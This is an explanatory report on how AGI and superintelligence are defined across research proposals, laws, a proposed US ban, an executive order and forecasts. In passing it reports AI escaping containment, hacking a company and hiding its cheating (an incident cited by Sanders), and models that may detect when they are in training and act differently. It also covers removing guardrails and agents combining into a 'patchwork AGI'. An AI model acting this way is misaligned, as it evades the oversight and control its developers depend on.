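Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in Montreal in June 2025 to develop the Scientist AI. It started with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). The Gates Foundation added a grant for safety benchmarks and algorithms that August, and in July 2026 Nvidia donated computing resources to train and evaluate parts of the system, according to LawZero (2026). In September, Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars, less than 1% of what Nvidia alone invested in OpenAI in February. Soltys (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that the money will help pay for a Berlin office and a partnership on computing power in Canada.

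LawZero has so far published research rather than a finished Scientist AI. The 2026 safety case specifies what the software that rewrites the training text must achieve, but doesn't include a complete algorithm. In LawZero's experiments on existing language models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters, researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence that was. The models could often answer perfectly. The researchers suggest that a model might use a similar signal to detect whether it is in training, which would make its behaviour in training a poorer guide to its behaviour afterwards.

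Bengio and colleagues planned to adapt existing language models as guardrails first, then train a Scientist AI from scratch. An adapted model could be useful sooner, but it would have learned by imitating people, which the full design is meant to avoid.

### Aguirre's triple intersection

Anthony Aguirre makes a less technical proposal in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. He reads AGI as "autonomous general intelligence" and thinks the main danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He proposes that developers build powerful tools that lack at least one of these properties.

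| High in | Example |
|---|---|
| Intelligence only | AlphaFold |
| Autonomy and intelligence | A driverless taxi |
| Generality and intelligence | A very capable chatbot that cannot take actions |
| Autonomy and generality | An office agent that attempts any task but often fails |
| All three | AGI in Aguirre's sense |

Aguirre's proposal would allow systems as different as AlphaFold, a bounded service and a Scientist AI. It also explains why Deep Blue worried nobody. People can usually switch off a narrow system or work around it, and they can ignore a chatbot that cannot act. A system with all three properties could respond to such attempts in ways its developers had not foreseen.

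But two of these properties can be enough for serious harm. A program that finds and exploits security flaws without supervision is narrow, but it could still shut down a hospital. Aguirre accepts that risk increases before all three properties are present, and would require more evidence of safety as a system gains more of them. He wants legal limits to support the proposal. Because all three properties are matters of degree, enforcing it would require a threshold for each.

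*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) proposes another stage between narrow and general AI. An adaptive system would perform well on diverse tasks without hyperparameters, the settings people choose before training, such as the number of layers in a network. Kriuk says no such system exists yet. A general system would also form its own goals, so an adaptive system would lack part of what worries Aguirre. But removing hyperparameters also removes ways for people to control or inspect a system, so Kriuk's target, though lower than AGI, is not clearly safer.

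Making a model more intelligent or general usually takes a lot of data and computing power, but making it autonomous may take only a short program. This possibility is central to an older dispute about whether AI should be a tool or an agent.

### Why tools tend to become agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised the distinction in 2012 in a critique of the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. His example was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it but leaves the driver to decide whether to follow it. An agent would also do the driving. Karnofsky thought that developers could make even very powerful AI work like Google Maps, and that the institute had neglected this possibility.

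Drivers can easily check a map because they understand roads. If a tool recommended a 10,000-step plan for redesigning a country's power grid, officials might have no practical way to check it, and approving it would be much like letting an agent act. Drexler proposes having separate services criticise the plan and suggest alternatives. This helps if the critics are good and don't miss the same flaws as the planner.

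The writer Gwern Branwen made the economic objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). An agent saves people the time of approving and carrying out each step, so companies that use agents will outcompete those that don't. Branwen also argued that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can choose its own data, calculations and experiments will learn more than one that waits for instructions.

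Suppose a task has 200 steps, each of which takes an AI 30 seconds, and a person needs five minutes to review a step.

| Arrangement | AI's time | Human review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every step | 100 minutes | 1,000 minutes | 18 hours 20 minutes |
| A person approves the 10 riskiest steps | 100 minutes | 50 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| No approval | 100 minutes | None | 1 hour 40 minutes |

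Approving every step makes the task 11 times as slow, and few companies would accept that if their competitors did not. Approving only the riskiest steps adds 50 minutes, which is much easier to justify. Shah and colleagues likewise suggest that systems check with users before important, irreversible actions, much as OpenAI's Codex already does. But such a system is still an agent, with some supervision, so it gives up much of what Karnofsky wanted from a tool. It also relies on a person or program to recognise which steps are risky.

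The market has mostly moved in the direction Branwen expected. In a survey McKinsey published in November 2025, 23% of respondents said their organisation was scaling up an AI agent somewhere in the business, and another 39% said it had started experimenting with agents. Use was still limited, since no more than 10% reported scaling agents in any single business function. The survey is a year old, and models have since become much better at long tasks.

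People still buy tools where they work well. AlphaFold became very useful to biologists without acting on its own, and a doctor may want a second opinion from a system that can't change a prescription. Bengio and colleagues hope that if people can get many of AI's benefits from safer systems, governments will find it easier to agree on restricting the most dangerous ones. But LawZero's own *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions of the Scientist AI as a direction of the group's current research.

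### How a loop turns a predictor into an agent

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent. A short program queries it for the action most likely to achieve a goal, carries out that action, adds the result to the next query and repeats. The Scientist AI has no memory of earlier queries and no goal of its own, but the program supplies both. A user could apply the same loop to running a greenhouse or building a weapon.

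The predictor is still useful, because the goal is written in the program, where an engineer can read and change it, while a goal that emerged during training would be hard to find. In LawZero's design, any actions go through separate code of this kind, and the guardrail can withhold a risky prediction. So the loop can be fairly safe if whoever runs it keeps the guardrail and chooses a reasonable goal.

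It offers little protection against someone who removes the guardrail. A more honest and accurate predictor would also be more useful to such a person. *Misalignment or misuse?* by Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) describes a similar tension for AGI. They argue that many current alignment methods plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a system that reliably does what people want can also help people who want to cause harm. They think that alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle. Access restrictions also help, but only while the developer controls the model. Once someone has stolen or published its weights, anyone with enough computing power can run it in a loop.

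### When services form an agent together

Drexler's services avoid this problem only if the connections between them are also bounded. In the drug example, officials choose the programme of tests. To save time, the ministry might let another service choose it. It might then let a budgeting service order more tests whenever the results are poor, and a purchasing service hire more laboratories. Together, the services would then pursue a cure over years, acquire resources and recover from setbacks, even though nobody designed an agent and each service still did only its own job.

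In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind warned that agents that individually fall short of AGI could reach general ability by combining their skills, forming a "patchwork AGI". Most safety research assumes that AGI will arrive as one system, so developers test and align systems one at a time. DeepMind's own plan from earlier that year left out structural risks, and Bengio and colleagues' 2026 safety case covers only a single predictor.

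Testing every combination is impractical, because 1,000 services form 499,500 pairs and far more groups of three or more. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose controlling the environment in which agents interact. Agents would trade services in a closed or partly closed market with auditable records, reputations that agents can lose, and human oversight. The ministry could apply the same idea by making every budget expire unless an official renews it, so that the collection would stop by default, whatever its members did.

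Such controls work better within a single organisation than on the open internet. A ministry can set rules for the services it buys, but it can't stop a service from hiring an outside agent unless it also controls that service's connections and money. Rules for agents from many companies would have to come from common standards or law.

### What engineering can settle

Whether a Scientist AI would be free of hidden goals is an engineering question. LawZero can train small versions, try to provoke them into manipulating their users, and check whether larger versions become more honest, as its theory predicts. Engineers can also compare a collection of specialist systems with a general agent on the same work, and measure how often a guardrail misses dangerous actions or blocks harmless ones. These tests don't require a new law, although access to leading models would make them more informative.

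Even complete success in these tests would not stop another developer from building an unrestricted agent. Shah and colleagues similarly note that if only one company adopts safeguards against misuse, an attacker can switch to a less secure system. Bengio and colleagues compare the competition between companies and countries to a game whose only solution is global coordination. Their guardrail could protect a hospital from its own agent, but not from an agent that someone else runs without a guardrail.

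Aguirre's proposal depends most on coordination, because every developer would have to give up a profitable combination of abilities. Drexler's depends on it least, as long as collections of services remain competitive with agents. The spread of agents since 2025 makes that less likely, at least for office work and software. A company might still choose bounded services for a nuclear plant or a drug trial, where the harm from a mistake would outweigh the time an agent saves.

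## What laws and a proposed ban name instead of AGI

Stopping other people from running an agent without a guardrail takes a law or an international agreement, and lawmakers have to describe what they restrict in words that an inspector or a court can apply. The European Union and California both avoided the term AGI and relied on the amount of computing used to train a model. The best-known call for a ban uses "superintelligence", a word that Meta and Microsoft have adopted for things they want to build and that the US government now applies to all AI.

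### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre heads, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The one-sentence statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in".

The statement's introductory paragraph, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This standard is close to Bostrom's and lower than Google DeepMind's, which requires a system to beat large groups of experts.

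Tens of thousands of people signed, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. Mowshowitz reports that in the organisers' own polling, 64% agreed with the position and 5% supported the status quo.

The definition excludes AlphaFold and other narrow tools. Because it does not mention autonomy, it would cover a chatbot that could outthink everyone but take no actions, which Aguirre's proposal would allow. It might also cover an advanced enough version of Bengio's Scientist AI, since a predictor able to check a superintelligent agent could itself count as superintelligent.

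The Statement defines superintelligence more precisely than it defines the conditions for lifting the prohibition. It does not specify what share of scientists makes a consensus, how to measure public support, or who decides. Scientists would also have to reach their consensus from theory and weaker systems, because the prohibition would prevent them from studying superintelligence itself. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, described it as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense.

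Critics object that nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce a banned system. Developers can predict fairly well how much a larger model will improve at predicting text, but not whether it will outperform every chemist. A model's abilities also depend on the software around it, as GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores showed, so a system could be legal when training ended and illegal after an update to that software.

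This would be a serious fault in a statute that copied the Statement's wording. It is less damaging to the Statement's aim, because a law can instead forbid something that is easier to check and comes well before the danger, as speed limits do. But any such limit will also block some harmless systems, and somebody has to decide how many it is acceptable to block.

### A bill with a lower bar

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, defines the term in two ways. A system qualifies if its abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" over "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if developers could easily modify it to reach that level. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes undermining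 the US government.

The first part is much closer to AGI than to what the Statement describes. A system that equaled typical office workers at 90% of desk tasks but surpassed the best at none would fall far short of the Statement's definition, but under the bill it would be an artificial superintelligence. The summary does not specify which humans the system must match or how many tasks make a broad range. Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that existing language models already have the breadth and depth of an individual person. If a court agreed, the bill would ban models that millions of people use.

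This uncertainty matters because a person who tried to get around the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company would face the "corporate death penalty".

The bill partly addresses the objection about training runs by applying earlier. It would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before starting development. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify one's own functions.

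Evaluators can test for such abilities now, but some current systems may already have them. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) raises this objection and says the sponsors' own account supports it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders's announcement cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment, hacked the AI company Hugging Face and tried to hide their cheating. If that was deception, a ban on systems that can deceive people would apply to models that already exist. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI, but that does not settle how many of today's leading models it would affect.

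### The same word as a company goal

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, used "superintelligence" for a product in his July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*. He described an assistant that has detailed knowledge of its user, helps with the user's own goals, and perhaps runs on glasses that pick up what the user sees and hears. He said others in the industry planned instead to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work.

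The letter sets no test of ability. "Personal" describes who directs the system and what it is for, so a personal superintelligence could be the kind of system that the Statement would prohibit, with a copy for every user. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has since used "superintelligence" for something much more alarming. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes him as finding it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are in every field.

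Microsoft's version limits the system itself. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (November 2025), Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Microsoft's AI division, proposed very advanced systems that always serve people, work on particular problems and tend to specialise in one domain. He ruled out an "unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy".

Suleyman's main example was medical diagnosis, where a Microsoft system had correctly diagnosed 85% of a set of difficult published cases, while doctors working without colleagues or reference books diagnosed about 20%. A system that beats every doctor at diagnosis and does nothing else is narrow AI by most definitions, including the Statement's. Microsoft can therefore pursue much of what it calls superintelligence without building anything the Statement's signatories want to prohibit, but Meta's letter contains no similar assurance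 about Meta's plans.

### How Europe and California draw the line

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the "general-purpose AI model", which it defines as a model that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different applications. The wording resembles a definition of AGI without the comparison to humans. In July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines with a rough test, under which a model normally counts if its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

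Stricter rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These have capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the field advances. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, though its provider can present evidence to the contrary. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its test results and number of users. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

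California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, applies to "frontier models". These are foundation models (models trained on broad data for general use) whose training took more than $10^{26}$ operations. Their developers must publish information about them and report critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

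Neither law forbids training a model above its threshold. Mistakes therefore do less harm than under a ban, since the developer of a harmless model that exceeds the threshold faces extra testing and paperwork rather than prison.

### An invented model and three thresholds

Engineers often estimate the computing needed to train a language model with a simple formula:

$$\text{operations} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

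The 6 is the approximate number of operations needed per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more.

Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens. The total is

$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.2 \times 10^{13}) \approx 2.9 \times 10^{25}$$

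The EU would presume that this model poses a systemic risk, but California would not classify it as a frontier model. Either of two changes could alter that result. If the model had a sparse design, it might use only 40 billion of its parameters for any one token, and only those count in the formula. Or the company might use another $8 \times 10^{25}$ operations for reinforcement learning after the first stage of training, and both laws would count those operations.

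| Version | Operations | EU general-purpose ($10^{23}$) | EU systemic risk ($10^{25}$) | California frontier ($10^{26}$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $2.9 \times 10^{25}$ | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sparse | $2.9 \times 10^{24}$ | Yes | No | No |
| Original with more reinforcement learning | $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The sparse version might be nearly as capable as the original, although its total is ten times lower.

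### What computing thresholds miss

Better training methods also reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. If they cut it by two-thirds every year, matching a model that takes $10^{26}$ operations to train today would take about $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ in two years and $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ in three. A fixed threshold would then no longer cover some models as capable as those it once covered. The EU lets the Commission amend its threshold, and SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the definition every year from 2027.

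Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, which transfers some of the large model's ability at much lower cost. The AI Act's preamble counts the computing used to generate such training data. California's definition lists the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, but does not mention generated data.

A larger gap is that neither law's threshold counts the computing done when a customer uses the model. The original 400-billion-parameter model needs about $8 \times 10^{11}$ operations to produce a token, so a 1,000-token answer takes about $8 \times 10^{14}$. A million tokens of reasoning before the answer would take 1,000 times as many operations, and might let the model solve a problem it would otherwise fail.

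Newsom made a related criticism in 2024, when he vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, partly because its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. Smaller, specialised models, he argued, might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same $10^{26}$ figure but imposes lighter duties.

Legislators accepted these faults because developers know roughly how much computing they will use before they start. The AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it. No definition of AGI could support such a rule, because officials would first have to agree on the tasks, the comparison group and the permitted tools, and then wait for a finished model to test. Computing is also expensive, so most universities and small companies stay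 below the threshold.

The amount of computing used to train a model is therefore a reasonable way to decide which models need closer examination, but a poor measure of how dangerous they are. The EU can designate models below its threshold, so its law deals with efficiently trained models better than California's does, although designating them requires the kind of judgement that the threshold was meant to avoid.

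Some American bills do name AGI. One would create an AGI steering committee at the Department of Defense to follow the technology's development and assess its military uses, according to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation. A government can study AGI without knowing exactly what counts as AGI. A 2025 Senate bill that would penalise developers refers instead to an "advanced artificial intelligence system". Its text, on Congress.wiki, sets a fine of at least $1 million a day for deploying one without meeting the bill's requirements.

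### "Super Intelligence" as the official name for all AI

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the instruction covers letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. Existing laws, regulations and contracts stay as they are.

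The order uses federal law's existing definition of artificial intelligence. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* gives the text, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives people have set. The order's term "Super Intelligence" therefore includes even a spam filter, which predicts which messages are junk.

| System | The Statement | Sanders and Casar's bill | Microsoft | Executive order |
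|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | No | No | No | Yes |
| Better than every doctor at diagnosis, and nothing else | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Equal to typical people at most cognitive tasks | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Far better than everyone at nearly all cognitive tasks | Yes | Yes | Only with limits on its autonomy | Yes |

Trump had told the United Nations a week earlier that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, notes that the new name was already a technical term. The change may extend beyond official documents. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, reports that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence and possible changes to existing laws.

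On the day of the order, technology executives also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) describes it as a voluntary framework for self-regulation. Because the Accord is voluntary, no court has to decide whether a particular model is superintelligent. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). But a week before the Accord, Casar had said of voluntary commitments that no other industry works this way.

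Not everyone has adopted the new name. Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", and Giella found federal web pages that use both terms. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for a leading language model that had reached or nearly reached superintelligence.

The renaming need not affect a ban in court, because a statute can define its own terms, as Sanders and Casar's bill does, but it makes the public argument harder to follow. The government's website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, says that the country is in a race for Super Intelligence and intends to win. It also uses the name for a science programme from 2025 and for the export of ordinary AI products. A reader who knows the Statement could take this as a promise to build what its signatories want to prohibit, while someone who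 knows only the official usage could think that Sanders wants to ban ordinary AI products. If the Future of Life Institute repeated its poll today, it would have to explain the word to respondents first.

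## How the definition moves the forecast date

Anyone who forecasts AGI has to define it first. Two forecasters who agree about how fast AI is improving can still predict dates decades apart if their definitions differ. The clearest evidence that wording matters comes from a survey in which AI researchers answered two questions that should have had nearly the same answer.

### Every task and every occupation

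In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 1,714 respondents answered a question about tasks and 774 answered one about occupations.

The task question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The occupation question was about "full automation of labor", the point at which people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, the researchers told respondents to consider what was feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore work such as jury service, for which being human is itself an advantage.

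| | 10% chance | 50% chance | 50% chance in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Full automation should therefore be feasible no later than high-level machine intelligence, but respondents put it 69 years later. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that researchers surveyed in 2016 gave full automation a 50% chance within 122 years.

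Grace and colleagues do not know the cause but suggest several possibilities. Only the task question asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents who got the occupation question had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon at work may bring to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not. Some people may also have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations or, despite the instructions, taken automation to mean actual adoption.

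The RAND report makes that last explanation more plausible, because it contains the same misreading. Sarma and colleagues write that full automation "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", although survey respondents were told to disregard deployment. Disruption seems a weaker explanation, since it would have to be enormous to account for a 69-year gap.

The form of the question also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents estimated the probability of reaching a milestone by certain years, and the other half estimated the years by which that probability would reach certain levels. For high-level machine intelligence, the first method produced a median 34 years away and the second a median 17 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two with equal weight.

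Later surveys are hard to compare with this one even when they use the same term. In a 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), "human-level machine intelligence" meant doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. In a more recent survey of people who follow AI closely, the term meant being better than humans at every cognitive task, and the median forecast was 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. That definition leaves out physical work and cost. The 17-year gap between 2030 and 2047 therefore reflects differences in definition, respondents and survey date, and the effect of each can't be determined from the two medians alone.

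### Forecasts made in 2026

One of the most demanding definitions in current use comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th percentile of 2025 professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. This limit could exclude very capable systems, as GPT-6 Astra's expensive run on ARC-AGI-3 suggests.

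Shane Legg's "Minimal AGI" is a much lower bar. On Google DeepMind's podcast, he defined it as an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. He reserves "full AGI" for a system that can also do what exceptional people do. On November 25, 2026, he put the chance of Minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

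Demis Hassabis says AGI must have the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he would test it with the physics of 1911. He expects it in two to three years, though Kanchwala notes that earlier in 2026 Hassabis had said three to five. Hassabis and Legg don't necessarily disagree, because a system could do what people typically do a year or two before it could do everything people can.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts separate milestones instead of "AGI". *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts two of them. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" exists roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. A "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all office work.

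Metaculus, an online platform that combines many people's predictions, has a weaker and a stronger AGI question. The weaker one requires a single system to pass a Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of an American university entrance exam, and learn an old video game. The stronger one requires a pass on a Turing test, high scores on written questions and programming problems, and a robot that can assemble a complicated model car.

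The investor Nathan Benaich publishes an annual review with predictions for the following twelve months. In *The State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026) says that he grades them each year. The last of this year's nine predictions is just "AGI 2027", as Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, and it doesn't define AGI.

| Forecaster | Made in 2026 | What has to happen | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
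| LEAP experts | April–May | Top-tenth performance at 90% of non-physical work, within the cost limit | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May | The same | Median 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus, weaker question | After mid-May | Four tests without robotics | Median September 2027 |
| Metaculus, stronger question | After mid-May | Four tests including robotics | Median November 2030 |
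| Benaich | October | "AGI", undefined | 2027 |
| Hassabis | October | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years |
| AI Futures Project | November | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | November | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Legg | November | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |

LEAP's forecasts imply later dates than they appear to, because its organisers asked when a majority of the panel would agree that AGI existed, assuming that this happens before 2100. The median expert gave agreement by then an 80% chance. If the probabilities can simply be multiplied, the 50% chance of agreement by 2050 falls to 40%, and the chance doesn't reach 50% until about 2057.

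### Definition, forecaster and date of forecast

The two Metaculus questions come closest to isolating the effect of the definition, because they appear on the same platform on the same day and have similar numbers of forecasters. Their median dates are 38 months apart. The robot requirement probably accounts for much of that gap, since language models already do well on written exams and programming problems.

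Even so, the platform's forecasts are not very consistent with each other. On another Metaculus question, the median forecast is that the first superintelligence will appear 28 months after weak AGI. Counting from September 2027, that would be January 2030, ten months before the stronger kind of AGI. Medians do not add up exactly, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for the stronger AGI question. But the result resembles the AI Impacts survey, in which respondents also expected the more inclusive achievement first.

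A forecast date can depend heavily on the forecaster. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, for example, both forecast the "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and a fuller copy of it give their medians.

| | December 2025 | April 2026 |
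|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 |

In April the two men worked together, used the same definition and had the same evidence, but their forecast dates were still two years apart. Each had also moved his date by about a year and a half since December.

Forecasters disagree in this way even when the question is well defined. In a 2025 LEAP survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of the experts put the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. OpenAI's model solved one the following year. Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey had expected this to take 27 years.

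Differences between forecasters also explain most of the gap between LEAP and the AI Futures Project. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI would have more ability than LEAP's definition requires, and Lifland and colleagues give it at least a 35% chance before 2028. LEAP's median figures imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Both estimates can be right only if such a system, once built, has just a 57% chance of being on sale, affordable and acknowledged by the panel more than a decade later. A ban or a catastrophe might keep it off the market, but cost alone is unlikely to, because computing usually gets cheaper. The two groups must therefore have disagreed about how soon AI will have these abilities, at least when LEAP ran its survey in the spring.

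The groups with shorter forecasts have been more accurate, though only over a short period. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months tended to happen in six to 18. Sarma and colleagues caution that accuracy on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy about an unprecedented event.

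New evidence has moved forecasts in both directions. Metaculus's median date for weak AGI was April 2027 in a 2025 copy of its question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). The median had slipped to June 2028 in an early 2026 copy of Metaculus's list, then moved up to September 2027 later that year. For the stronger question, 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports a median that was 50 years away in 2020 and stood at 2033 in February 2026.

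The AI Futures Project updated its forecast in November in response to a single report. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for some 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4% even in their most aggressive model. Kokotajlo had given even odds in August of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. By the November update, all of them thought one was likely in 2027.

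Their simpler methods gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, so the date still depended on the method even after they settled the definition. A week later, with access to the same report, Mowshowitz (2026) estimated in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the chance of reaching the same milestone in 2027 was somewhat under 50%.

### What an extra condition does to a probability

Adding a condition to a definition can never make it more likely that a system will meet it by a given date. The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the other if the first is true:

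$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \text{ given } A) \leq P(A)$$

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 55% chance that by the end of 2030 some AI system will do 90% of desk tasks as well as a top professional. If such a system exists, the forecaster sees an 80% chance that one will cost no more than five times a human wage. If one meets that cost limit, the forecaster sees a 50% chance that a system within the limit will also control a robot that can do ordinary manual jobs. Adding the cost limit lowers the probability from 55% to 44%, and adding the robot requirement lowers it to 22%. The table repeats the calculation for two other years, assuming the added conditions become easier to meet over time.

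| By the end of | Desk tasks | And within the cost limit | And with a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 35% | 35% × 60% = 21% | 21% × 30% ≈ 6% |
| 2030 | 55% | 55% × 80% = 44% | 44% × 50% = 22% |
| 2035 | 80% | 80% × 90% = 72% | 72% × 75% = 54% |

If the probabilities rise steadily between those years, the median date is mid-2030 for desk tasks alone, early 2032 with the cost limit and mid-2035 with the robot. A newspaper could report these as three forecasts of AGI spanning five years, although one person held all three opinions on the same day.

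The rule applies only when one definition includes all the requirements of the other. LEAP's definition is stricter about cost than "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" but looser about ability, so either could be more probable.

### What forecasters use instead of AGI

*Transformative AI* is defined by its effects. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky defined it as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often translate this into a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, from about 3% a year to 30%. The term is useful for planning for effects on society because it covers a large collection of narrow systems as well as a single general one. It is little use as a warning, because growth figures arrive after the change has begun.

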